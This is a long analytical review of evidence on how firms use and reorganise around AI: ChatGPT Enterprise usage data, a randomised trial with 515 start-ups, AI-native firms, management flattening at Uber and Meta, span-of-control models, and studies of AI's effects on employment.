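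### Newer evidence from ChatGPT

AI use at work has grown a great deal since these studies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records up to March 2026 from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that employers buy and manage for their staff. All five authors were employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT Enterprise.

The system's output of text and code for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for organisations that had adopted it by June 2025 grew nearly fourfold, so they accounted for about half of the total growth. Adoption rates are therefore a poor measure of how much firms use AI, because they don't change when existing adopters use it more.

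The increase does not show that firms have reorganised. Output can rise because the system gives longer answers to the same questions. Growth also accelerated for all customers at the same time, in early 2026, regardless of how long they had used the product. If firms needed time to rebuild their work around AI before using more of it, growth should have accelerated first among the earliest adopters. The timing suggests a common cause, such as better models.

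Six months after adoption, use of ChatGPT had spread across most kinds of work. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, executives and founders 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. More than half of users used it for documentation or technical writing in a given week.

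People often used AI for tasks that matched their job titles. Finance staff asked about tax, and engineers asked for help with faulty code. This fits people using AI within their existing jobs better than it fits roles merging. But technical and digital tasks were also common in many non-technical jobs, which might mean that marketing staff, for example, now do work they once passed to engineers. It is impossible to tell without a record of what they did before.

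These customers are not typical employers. Among American listed companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the others. Young companies may have reorganised more. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning, which found that start-ups built around AI were smaller and flatter than comparable firms and employed a larger share of engineers. But start-ups have no old jobs to redesign, so they are weak evidence of how established companies would change.

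Chatterji and colleagues say they did not measure changes in organisational routines. They also recorded each user's job title only once, so their data would not show whether a heavy user's role had merged with a colleague's three months later. To find out how far firms like these have reorganised, researchers would have to combine usage records with each firm's job titles, duties and reporting lines over several years.

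## Whether firms that reorganise perform better

Few established firms have redesigned jobs around AI, so most of the evidence on whether this improves performance comes from start-ups or from the earlier adoption of computers. Firms often gained little from computers until they also changed how people worked.

### Computers and the work around them

*Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes a large maker of medical products, given the name MacroMed. The company bought computer-controlled machines to make a wider range of goods. It also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. But the workers ran the new machines much like the old ones. One of them believed that productivity depended on not stopping a machine to switch products. That made sense with the old equipment, but with the new machines it let half-finished goods pile up and wasted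 the machines' flexibility. Management eventually put the machines in a new factory with a handpicked young staff who hardly knew the old methods. Productivity rose so much there that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

Economists call two investments complements if each is worth more when a firm also makes the other. For example, new software alone might raise a firm's output by 2% and new working practices alone might lower it by 1%, while the two together raise it by 8%. A firm that tries only one would conclude that it isn't worth much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt warn that buying computers without reorganising, or while reorganising only partly, can reduce productivity.

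Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for this pattern in data on American firms. They found that firms tended to invest in computers, reorganised workplaces and new products together, and that each was linked to larger productivity gains when combined with the others. In their 1999 working paper, a reorganised workplace meant broader jobs for ordinary workers, more decisions made lower down and more self-managing teams. Their findings therefore concern job redesign with some extra autonomy rather than task-based organisation.

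These results don't prove that reorganising made the firms more productive. A well-run company may both choose good computers and trust its workers, and it would probably have outperformed its rivals anyway. Bresnahan and colleagues also focused less on productivity than on the demand for skilled workers. *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, a later study of the same question, notes that they dealt with productivity "more peripherally".

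### Losses before gains

A firm that adopts a technology requiring new ways of working can expect to do worse while it learns them. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because performance dips before it rises above its starting point. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs of it in American manufacturing, working with the Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The AI they studied included machine vision, AI-enabled robots and software for maintenance or sales forecasts. About 23% of factories used some form of this AI in 2021.

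They scored each factory by how many of these technologies and applications it used. Among about 28,500 factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3% lower productivity, after allowing for differences in size, equipment, management and other technology. They also compared about 55,000 firms with their own earlier results, and the same increase in AI use between 2012 and 2017 was associated with about 2% lower productivity. But for each standard deviation of AI use in 2017, firms' employment grew by about 0.8 percentage points more by 2021, and their output per worker by about 0.3 points more.

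Using another method, McElheran and colleagues estimate an initial loss of 44%. This method relies on whether managers said that a lack of AI expertise was holding them back, and assumes that such expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. The estimate describes factories that adopted AI because they had the expertise and would not have done so otherwise, about 3% of the sample. The researchers don't consider a loss of that size typical.

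Productivity fell most at factories more than 25 years old. As they took up AI, they dropped management routines that had been working, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI cut productivity at the older factories by 68%, again for the marginal adopters, and that losing these routines would by itself have cut it by about 32%. They conclude that the routines explain roughly half of the loss. That share is on the high side, because other causes would still have had to cut productivity from 68% of its original level to 32%, a further fall of more than half.

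Old habits kept MacroMed from benefiting from its new machines, but in the older factories, abandoning old routines seems to have caused much of the fall in productivity. A firm that reorganises therefore has to work out which habits only suited the old technology and which it still needs, and it may not find out until productivity falls.

The factory data can't show that reorganising caused the later growth, because the surveys measured AI adoption and management routines rather than how firms divided work into jobs. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, so they may overstate the recovery. Generative AI may cause a smaller dip, since a firm can give office workers a chatbot without rebuilding a production line. But a firm that reorganises jobs will still need time to train people and correct its mistakes.

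### A trial with 515 start-ups

Speeding up one step of a long process saves little time overall. In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Nielsen gives the example of a process with ten equally long steps. If AI doubles the speed of one step, the whole process still takes 95% as long. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) argue that firms often miss larger gains because they don't know where in their work AI would help most, which they call the mapping problem.

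To test the idea, they ran a randomised trial in an online start-up programme at the business school INSEAD. The trial included 515 firms, with a median team size of four. Just over half had launched a product, and about a third had revenue. Every firm received about $25,000 in AI credits and tools and a three-hour technical session each week.

The two groups differed in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control firms learned standard methods for entrepreneurs, such as describing their ideal customer and testing ideas cheaply. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganised production around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after. They saw four main cases:

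- Gamma, which makes presentation software, used AI to spot patterns in how customers used its product and to generate new versions. One product manager could then release features that had previously taken a team.
- At Ryz Labs, the founder gave the same product description to several AI coding tools and tested the resulting prototypes with users, instead of choosing one design and spending months on it.
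- FazeShift automated an eight-step process for collecting customers' payments, in which clerks had carried information from one program to another. People now handle only the exceptions.
- Ranger sold software testing as a manual service, learned which parts were routine and automated them. It could therefore put off raising money from investors.

FazeShift's process is close to an AI chain, and Gamma's case is nearer to a merger of roles. So the workshops covered job redesign, new production methods and new business models, and the trial can't show which of these lessons helped.

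Firms that saw the cases did better on most measures:

| Outcome | Firms shown the cases, compared with control firms | What founders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) | New uses they had found |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Work finished each week |
| Paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely to win any | Whether they had paying customers |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Revenue during the programme |
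| Outside capital | About $220,000 (39.5%) less | How much they wanted to raise |
| Labour | No change | Roles they wanted to fill |

The additional uses of AI were mainly in product development and strategy. Both groups used it about equally for writing and research. The firms shown the cases also completed more internal tasks, such as building products and financial models, but no more sales calls or investor meetings. Nielsen infers that redesign helps most where a firm has more demand than it can serve. A company short of customers gains little from building its product faster, unless a better product attracts them.

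This is the strongest evidence that learning how to reorganise around AI can improve a firm's results. The firms that saw the cases were chosen at random, so better management or better founders are unlikely to explain the difference. Both groups had the same AI tools but different ideas about how to use them, which commentators have sometimes missed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that firms with AI will outcompete firms without it (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*), but the trial could not test this because it had no group without AI.

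### Who gained, and by how much

Most of the firms didn't double their revenue. Kim, Kim and Koning found the largest difference when they compared the most successful tenth of each group, so a typical firm probably gained much less than the average suggests. The firms that gained weren't simply those that started ahead or had technically trained founders, so it's hard to predict which firms would benefit from similar advice.

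The sums were also small by the standards of an established company. One start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers in ten weeks, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. That is impressive for a new firm, but a few new customers can double a start-up's revenue and make no visible difference to a bank's.

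Kim, Kim and Koning also estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by about 26%. Over 2.7 extra uses, that compounds to almost exactly the 1.9-fold difference between the groups, so in this calculation the whole gain comes from the number of uses. If some founders earned more because they copied Ranger and sold a service before building a product, the true effect of each use is smaller.

Most of the data came from weekly reports by the founders. Two people independently checked each reported use of AI and removed duplicates, and a third settled disagreements. This guards against padded lists, but founders who had spent weeks hearing about clever uses of AI may still have noticed and reported more of their own. Reports of winning a paying customer are less open to interpretation. In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides points out that the trial counted completed tasks but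 didn't measure their quality or the number of errors. A firm that replaces its designer with AI might finish more pages without yet knowing that customers dislike them.

The capital and labour figures reflect how much money founders hoped to raise and which roles they wanted to fill, not actual spending or employment. Some founders may have sought less money because they had studied the Ranger case, which described a company that delayed raising money, and had come to admire that strategy. Since most teams had only a few people, ten weeks was too short to learn whether reorganisation reduces employment.

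### Why a start-up is a poor model for a large firm

A founder with three colleagues can hear about FazeShift and change how the whole company works the same day. At a large firm, the same change might involve several departments, a works council and a customer contract that specifies who checks the work. In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau expects much more resistance at large firms and is unsure whether the same training would work there.

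The factory study partly supports that doubt, since younger firms coped better with AI than older ones. Young firms that aimed to enter new markets also lost less at first. The start-ups in the trial were young and had chosen to join a programme about AI, so they were about as ready for the advice as any firms could be. But a large firm has more processes in which to find savings, and it can apply one improvement to thousands of transactions. The trial shows that small firms can achieve some gains quickly, but not whether the potential gains at large firms are bigger or smaller.

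### Start-ups built around AI

Another way to test whether organising differently improves performance is to study companies built around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares such start-ups with others of the same industry and cohort. The main sample was 2,891 companies from Y Combinator, an American start-up programme, between 2020 and 2024. About a third described themselves as AI companies. Kim and Koning matched most of the sample to Revelio's records of who worked at each company in January 2025.

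The AI-native firms were 25% smaller. Engineers' share of the staff was 13% higher, and the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Their hierarchies were half a level flatter on a seven-level seniority scale. Investors still valued them about as highly as the larger firms, so the AI-native firms were worth more per employee.

The difference in size between AI-native firms and others depends heavily on which firms are compared. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, AI start-ups in the Y Combinator sample averaged about 13 workers, while the others averaged 42. Most of that gap disappears when Kim and Koning compare firms in the same industry and cohort. In a broader sample of American firms with venture capital, the AI-native firms were only 12% smaller.

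The valuations are also hard to interpret because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn in future, as Buteau notes in *The rise of the AI native firm*. Investors were very keen on AI in these years, and some start-ups may have called themselves AI companies for that reason. High value per employee could therefore mean that small teams produce more, or that investors paid extra for companies that called themselves AI companies.

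Kim and Koning compared different companies at one time and didn't observe any company before and after a change, so the 25% doesn't show how much an existing firm could save by reorganising. The AI-native firms never had to retrain staff, renegotiate duties or keep an old service running during the switch. Their founders may also have preferred small teams regardless of the technology.

Many of them also sell a different product. A traditional design agency needs designers and copywriters for every presentation it makes for a client. Gamma sells software that customers use to make their own presentations, and has about 30 employees for millions of users. An agency could match that ratio only by becoming a software company, because even if it gave all its designers AI and reorganised their jobs, its staff would still have to deal with each client.

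Kim and Koning found evidence that building AI into the product matters more for headcount than internal reorganisation does. Start-ups that built AI into what they sold had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. Those whose job ads mentioned AI tools for staff, such as coding assistants, were no smaller than others after the researchers allowed for other differences. Job ads are a crude record of how people work, so this doesn't rule out gains from changing internal processes. But most established firms mean internal changes when they talk about reorganising around AI, and the study gives little reason to expect such changes to make them as lean as a new AI company.

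### What nobody has tested about staffing by task

Neither study tests whether task-based organisation improves results. In the trial, the firms shown the cases found more uses for AI, which may explain the whole gain. Kim, Kim and Koning didn't record whether these firms changed who did what. The median team had four people, so most firms probably had few fixed jobs, and people did whatever needed doing. The control firms were presumably just as flexible, so flexible staffing alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

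The comparison of AI-native firms doesn't show whether task-based work improves performance either, because the number of managers in a firm doesn't determine how it assigns work. A firm with few managers can still give each engineer a fixed job, and a large firm with many managers can assign people to projects by skill every week.

*Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) also links the gains from AI to a working method. It finds that start-ups gain little from AI unless they also use the lean start-up method, in which a firm tests early versions of a product on customers and revises it. AI that helps a firm discover new ideas worked best with prototypes, and AI that improves existing products worked best with controlled experiments. This supports the view that firms need suitable practices to benefit from AI, but a firm can run experiments with either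 fixed or flexible jobs. Likewise, MIT Sloan (2026) attributes the medical centre's success with staff-built AI tools to support for the people experimenting, which an organisation can provide without changing how it assigns other work.

In a proper test, researchers would give similar departments the same AI tools and the same help in finding uses for them. Some departments, chosen at random, would keep their existing jobs, and the others would assign people to tasks by skill and availability. The researchers would then compare output, errors and time lost to hand-offs. They would probably need more than a year, because performance may follow a J-curve, falling after a reorganisation before it rises.

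### Why company surveys can't settle it

A table in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) shows that most large studies of AI and company performance record whether firms have adopted AI. A German study in the table links AI use to higher productivity, and a French one links it to more volatile productivity growth, mainly at firms that buy AI rather than develop it. Neither result shows whether the firms had changed anyone's job.

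Consultancies sometimes also ask whether companies redesigned their work, and report that those that did got better returns from AI. This could happen even if redesign had no effect. Suppose a survey covers 100 well-run firms and 100 badly run ones. Half of the well-run firms and a tenth of the badly run ones profit from AI, whether or not they redesign their work. But 60 of the well-run firms redesign, compared with 20 of the badly run ones. Of the 80 firms that redesign, 32 (40%) profit, compared with 28 (23%) of the other 120. Redesign would look effective because well-run firms were more likely to try it.

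The answers also tend to come from one executive, who reports both the redesign and the return. Because "redesign" is a vague term, she may remember a project as a redesign if it made money, but say that the firm only tried out some software if it failed. In Deloitte's survey, leaders reported redesigning key processes more often than redesigning jobs. A finding that "redesign" raises returns could therefore refer to a new order of steps, new duties or a new organisation chart. Many of the firms that publish such findings also sell help with these changes.

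Pessimistic surveys deserve the same scrutiny. The Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers* (2026) cites a 2025 paper from an MIT team for the widely repeated finding that 95% of companies investing in generative AI got no return. Nielsen objects that the figure covered only custom-built tools. The paper also counted a tool as successful only if it measurably affected profit within about six months, and it ignored what staff gained from using chatbots on their own. By that standard, many of the American manufacturers that first lost productivity and later grew would have counted as failures.

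## What happens when firms remove layers of management

Firms can also reorganise by removing managers. This is quicker than redesigning jobs, because nobody has to work out how AI changes each person's tasks. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a Korn Ferry survey in which about 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers the year before. Start-ups built around AI tend to be flatter too, but most never had those layers. An established firm has to find someone or something to do the work of the managers it removes.

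### Why firms have managers

Managers answer questions that their staff can't. If a data scientist's figures don't match the finance department's, she asks her team leader, who has probably seen the problem before. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, describe economic models in which workers learn to handle common problems and pass rare ones to managers, because this is cheaper than training everyone to solve everything. AI could reduce the need for such managers by answering the workers' questions.

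Managers also coordinate. No chief executive can read reports from thousands of people, so managers at each level collect information, summarise it and arrange the work of those below them. Every extra level adds delay and can distort the message. AI can write summaries, draft schedules and identify delays, so one person can keep track of more work.

Finally, managers monitor and motivate employees, and a hierarchy gives employees something to be promoted to. AI can track output and draft performance reviews, but it can't replace the chances of promotion that employees lose when a firm cuts management posts.

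The effect on managers also depends on how people use a tool. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, a study of earlier office software, distinguishes a tool's effect on how many people a manager can supervise from its effect on how much supervision those people need. AI might increase that need. If the data scientist produces three times as many reports and her team leader must approve each one, the team leader has more work.

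### Span and depth

Suppose a firm has 4,096 front-line workers and every manager has eight direct reports. It needs 512 managers for the workers, 64 above those, eight above them and one at the top. If every manager has 16 direct reports instead, the firm needs fewer than half as many managers but has only one fewer level of management.

| Span of control | Managers at each level, from the bottom | Levels of managers | Total managers |
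|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512, 64, 8, 1 | 4 | 585 |
| 16 | 256, 16, 1 | 3 | 273 |
| 64 | 64, 1 | 2 | 65 |

The number of levels is the logarithm of the number of workers divided by the logarithm of the span (the number of people each manager supervises), rounded up. Widening spans therefore reduces the number of managers faster than the number of levels.

Most managers are in the lowest layer of management, so most of the potential savings are there too. If the firm with a span of eight removed only its layer of eight senior managers, it would save eight salaries and leave the chief executive with 64 direct reports. A company that announces it has "removed a layer" may have cut a few senior managers or hundreds of front-line ones.

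### How far AI could widen spans

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, treats AI as a kind of capital that reduces the time a manager spends on each person. It reduces only the routine part. The rest goes on important decisions whose alternatives the firm can't cheaply try out first. At a newspaper, for example, AI can write up minor news items, but publishing a disputed article remains the editor's decision. The model calls this remaining time a floor:

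time per person = floor + (original time − floor) ÷ (1 + effect of AI)

The most people a manager can handle is the manager's total time divided by the time each person takes. For example, a manager who works 40 hours a week and spends five hours on each direct report, including two on decisions that a human has to make, can handle at most eight people.

| Routine work removed by AI | Hours per person | Largest span | Largest span if all five hours were routine |
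|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Half | 3.5 | 11.4 | 16 |
| Three quarters | 2.75 | 14.5 | 32 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 17.4 | 80 |
| All | 2 | 20 | No limit |

This manager can't handle more than 20 people, however good AI becomes. AI would have to remove five sixths of the routine work for the firm to raise the span from eight to 16, which would let it do without 312 of the 585 managers.

The hours in this example are invented. Farach's numbers are also illustrations, not estimates, and the paper assumes the floor rather than measuring it. The floor might also fall, because a firm that can cheaply try both options and keep the better one no longer needs a manager to choose in advance.

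The model also predicts that if AI helps the most skilled managers first, they can run bigger teams and their pay rises faster than other managers' pay, but if everyone faces the same floor, the others eventually catch up. This result assumes that managers' pay follows their teams' output and that nobody joins or leaves management, so it is a poor guide to a firm that is dismissing managers.

Other models don't always predict flatter firms. Farach cites one by Xu and colleagues in which spans of control shrink before they widen. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that AI makes the cheapest hierarchy no deeper than before, and possibly shallower, if the firm can remove any extra layer without raising its costs, including the cost of risk. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it is still sensible for a firm to check it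 before it removes layers.

### Evidence from public companies

Ewens and Giroud looked for flattening in the online résumés of people who worked at American public companies between 2016 and 2023. Since companies rarely publish full organisation charts, the researchers inferred them from job moves. If people often go from one role to another and seldom come back, the second role probably ranks higher. If they move in both directions, the two roles probably belong to the same layer. At the investment bank Jefferies, this method correctly ranked analysts below associates, associates below directors, and presidents at the top.

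The October 2025 version of the study covered more than 3,100 firms, which had ten layers on average. In a revised abstract, Ewens and Giroud report 3,454 firms with an average of six. The count depends a lot on the data and method, but in both versions firms reduced their layers after adopting AI.

The evidence for that finding is weaker than the sample size suggests. Farach cites it as coming from more than 3,100 firms, but in the October version the test of AI covered only 1,491. The test measured adoption by the share of a firm's job ads that asked for AI skills, and compared each firm with itself over time. When that share rose by ten percentage points, the number of layers fell by about 6%, which is less than one layer in a firm with ten. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and Ewens and Giroud call their tests under-powered because firms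 seldom change their number of layers.

The data also end in 2023. Most of the firms counted as adopters were recruiting AI specialists before chatbots were widely used, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when everyone in an office has a chatbot.

An earlier paper, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that as firms invested in AI, junior workers' share of the staff rose and the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. But managers' share can fall without anyone leaving management. If a firm with 20 managers and 80 junior workers hires 60 more juniors, managers drop from 20% of the staff to 12.5%. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Ewens and Giroud took their measures of AI adoption from Babina and colleagues.

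Between 2010 and 2022, American firms that increased their use of AI advertised for more managers, both in number and as a share of their vacancies. These firms could still have ended up with fewer managers if enough left, but the ads make it harder to believe that AI generally shrinks management. Other pressures can also add layers. Ewens and Giroud found that drug companies had about 4% more layers after the Covid pandemic, when they faced harder problems and higher demand.

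### What employers stopped asking for

*Skill Deprioritization*, a study of generative AI published in the journal Management Science, covers 1,820 listed American companies in the 12 months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers counted the job ads that asked for skills used in organising work, and compared 966 companies in industries highly exposed to generative AI with 854 in less exposed industries.

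| Skill | Change at more exposed firms, relative to the others | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring performance | −23.2% | Yes |
| Dividing work into tasks | −23.0% | Yes |
| Written communication | −21.4% | Yes |
| Coordination | −21.3% | Yes |
| Handling operational problems | −19.0% | Yes |
| Spoken communication | −18.5% | Yes |
| Resolving conflict | −20.1% | No |
| Designing incentives | −13.9% | No |
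| Assigning people and resources to tasks | −9.2% | No |
| Staffing | +17.6% | No |

The researchers say that demand for task allocation (the last two rows) and conflict resolution was more stable, which suggests that these depend more on human judgement. The claim of stability is doubtful for conflict resolution. The estimated fall is almost as large as the one for coordination, but less precise, so it is unclear whether demand fell or held steady. The estimate for staffing is even less precise. The evidence is stronger for assigning people and resources, where the estimated fall is much smaller.

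If that result holds, it is awkward for advocates of task-based organisation, who want software to assign work. In 2023, employers seemed more willing to do without people who divide work into tasks than without people who assign those tasks.

The study measured how exposed each company's industry was, not whether the company used AI. Job ads also show what employers expected to need. The researchers treat the results as early signals, not proof that firms had reorganised, and a 12-month period after ChatGPT's release could hardly show more.

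Exposed industries may also have cut recruitment for other reasons, such as the rise in interest rates. The researchers partly addressed this by controlling for each firm's total demand for staff, and ads for coordination and task division still fell. The results were much the same when they excluded technology and professional services companies. Exposed firms also advertised fewer management posts relative to other posts. That fits with managers supervising more people, but the researchers didn't observe how many people reported to each manager.

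### Uber

In September 2026 the ride-hailing company Uber announced about 3,300 job cuts, roughly a tenth of its staff. In *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, a memo to employees, chief executive Khosrowshahi (2026) blamed complexity left over from rapid growth. Staff had complained of slow debates and unclear authority. The company cut jobs that consisted mainly of coordination and nearly halved the number of "micro-teams", in which a manager has only one or two direct reports. It also reduced the number of people seven or more layers below the chief executive by 20%.

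Uber will cut its workforce by 10% and its number of managers by 20%, according to HRD's *Uber slashes 10% of workforce to flatten management ranks*. Everyone except the chief executive has a manager, so the average span (the number of direct reports per manager) is roughly the number of employees divided by the number of managers. These cuts would therefore raise the average span by only an eighth, for example from eight people to nine. Uber didn't need AI to make that work. A manager with one direct report adds a layer but does very little supervision.

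Khosrowshahi did not attribute the cuts to AI. Sriram, in *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID*, contrasts him with other technology executives and points to the spread of robotaxis as a different pressure. AI may still have played some part. When Uber cut personnel staff earlier in the year, a spokesperson denied any connection with AI, but NDTV notes that the company had said a month before that it would hire more slowly because of its own use of AI.

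### Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, increased the number of employees per manager much further. *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) reports that its new applied AI engineering team was to have 50 employees per manager. *Managers Who Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff Forced to Switch* (IBTimes UK) reports that some teams previously had about eight, and that Meta moved some engineering managers back into technical jobs with no direct reports.

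Meta also considered cutting some teams by up to 60%. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. In a June memo to staff, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg admitted to mistakes and said Meta would have fewer people report to each manager, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (2026). Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that by September the company was asking some engineers in the AI division whether they would like to lead teams again.

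Meta's partial retreat doesn't rule out AI widening spans. Going from eight people per manager to 50 is a far bigger jump than going from eight to 16. At a span of 50, a manager working 40 hours a week has at most 48 minutes a week for each person. That could have succeeded only if AI had taken over most of the managers' work.

### AI or cost-cutting?

Meta was removing managers before AI could plausibly have done their work. In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, it asked many managers and directors to move to non-management jobs or leave. Fortune (2023) reports that the company called this a "flattening" and wanted to become more efficient. Meta's later cuts continued this policy, which it had first justified by cost.

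AI can also cause cuts because it is expensive. Meta raised its annual capital spending forecast to between $125 billion and $145 billion in April 2026, and Uber had already exceeded its AI budget for the year. A firm may dismiss managers to help pay for AI, whether or not the technology can replace them. The organisation chart would look the same whether AI had replaced the managers or the firm had cut them to save money, and a study that compares AI investment with the number of layers would not separate the two causes.

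The results after the cuts are better evidence of whether AI has taken over managers' work. If it has, the remaining managers should be able to run larger teams without slower decisions or more mistakes, and the firm shouldn't need to bring managers back. Meta didn't meet these conditions in at least one division. It is too early to judge Uber, which mostly removed managers who had few people to manage.

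The evidence suggests that AI has contributed a little to flatter hierarchies, but that most of the recent cuts would have made financial sense to these companies anyway. The coordination model explains how AI could affect the number of people each manager supervises, but no study has yet tracked the results at firms that gave managers AI and larger teams.

### What the remaining managers and their teams lose

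People on larger teams wait longer for their manager's help. *Skill Deprioritization* models a manager as a queue, in which questions arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to answer. Suppose each person brings one question a day, the average answer takes half an hour and the manager works eight hours. With eight people, the average wait before the manager gets to a question is half an hour. With 12 people it is an hour and a half, and with 15 it is seven and a half hours. With 16, the queue keeps growing.

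AI shortens the queue by answering some questions, but it will probably answer the easy ones. Suppose half the questions take ten minutes on average and half take 50. If AI handles all the short ones and the firm doubles the team from eight to 16, the manager still gets eight questions a day. These now take 400 minutes instead of 240, and each waits more than four hours.

Some employees wait longer than others. André Spicer, a management scholar, told Fortune that in very flat teams managers overlook junior staff, the people in the middle lack direction, and the loudest employees take up most of the manager's attention. Large teams also tend to form unofficial hierarchies. The data scientist may still have a boss in practice, but nobody appointed that person, and she has no formal way to object to their decisions.

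Spicer says a manager should have a team of around seven people. He thinks AI could ease some of these problems by allocating tasks and advising employees, according to Fortune (2026). Zappos abolished managers without such help and eventually brought them back to refocus its staff on customers.

A manager of 50 people can't pass on every message. James Stanier, a technology chief quoted in HRD's *‘We’ve made mistakes’: Zuckerberg addresses Meta’s AI workforce shakeup*, says that if every decision goes through the manager, the firm has created "the worst bottleneck in the organisation". The team therefore has to make more decisions itself. That might suit experienced engineers, but only if the firm gives them the authority to make those decisions as well as the work.

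Some of the work managers do is easy to miss until they leave. The older American factories that lost productivity as they adopted AI had also dropped routines such as reviewing performance figures with their workers. An office that loses its team leaders could lose similar routines without anyone deciding to end them. According to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, the upheaval at Meta left low morale and a "mercenary" culture. But layoffs and cancelled plans may have done more damage than giving each manager so many direct reports.

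Employees also lose chances of promotion. In Ewens and Giroud's data, a company with twice as many layers as a similar one promotes about three percentage points more of its staff each year, compared with an average of 18%. Part of this link comes from the method, which uses promotions to identify layers. But a flatter hierarchy also has fewer management posts for people to be promoted into. When the firm with 4,096 front-line workers doubles its spans, its first-level management posts fall from 512 to 256, so half as many people get the chance to learn how to manage.

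## Whether jobs and pay grow or shrink, and for whom

A firm that cuts managers may hire more people elsewhere, so a flatter hierarchy doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Studies disagree about whether AI raises or lowers employment. One finds that American firms that spend heavily on AI go on to employ about 10% more people. Another finds that employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in other work. Both findings can be right, because the first study compares firms and the second compares occupations.

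### Firms that spend heavily on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched payment records with online work histories for 21,559 American firms. The payment records came from Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, and the work histories came from Revelio Labs. All three researchers work for the companies that supplied the data, Kharazian and Stevens for Ramp and Simon for Revelio.

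A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers ranked adopters by spending per employee in those months. The top third averaged about $34 per employee a month, and the rest about $3. The researchers compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later did.

Over the first 24 months, heavy spenders averaged 10.2% more employees than the comparison firms, and 12% more entry-level employees. The gap in total headcount widened from about 7% after six months to about 32% after 18 months. Heavy spenders added people in sales, administration, engineering and customer service, even though AI can do much of that work. Light spenders showed no detectable change in total or entry-level headcount.

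Fast-growing firms adopted AI first, so these results don't show that AI caused the growth. In the year before adoption, the median heavy spender grew by 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Using later adopters as the comparison removes much of this difference, since they also tend to grow quickly, but it doesn't explain why a firm adopted when it did. About a third of adopters had venture capital, and a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI subscriptions and recruit staff in the same month without either causing the other. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, headcount already differed significantly between the heavy spenders and the comparison firms.

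The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, so $34 per employee comes to about $900 a month, and it is hard to believe that this made firms grow by a third in 18 months. The evidence for a causal effect is strongest in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Heavy spenders there gained 13.4%, with no significant differences before adoption. No other sector showed a significant gain.

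The light spenders were much larger, with 193 employees on average. Heavy spenders employed only about 5% of workers at adopting firms.

 

Most employees of adopting firms therefore worked where AI made no detectable difference to headcount. Kharazian and colleagues say they don't know which practices led to growth, and they did not record whether any firm reorganised its jobs. They still advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, which goes further than their evidence allows.

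### Start-ups with exposed work

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, also used Revelio's staff records but reached a gloomier result. They studied 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. They compared firms by the estimated share of their tasks that was exposed to generative AI just before ChatGPT came out, rather than by whether they bought AI.

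Employment at start-ups whose work was fully exposed to generative AI fell by 8% within two quarters and stayed down. *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a summary from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where three of the researchers work, attributes the 8% fall to the "most exposed" start-ups. That wording makes a fall of this size sound more common than it was, because the average start-up had only 31% of its tasks exposed. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the average start-up lost about 2.5% of its staff, or roughly a quarter of one job at a firm with 11 employees.

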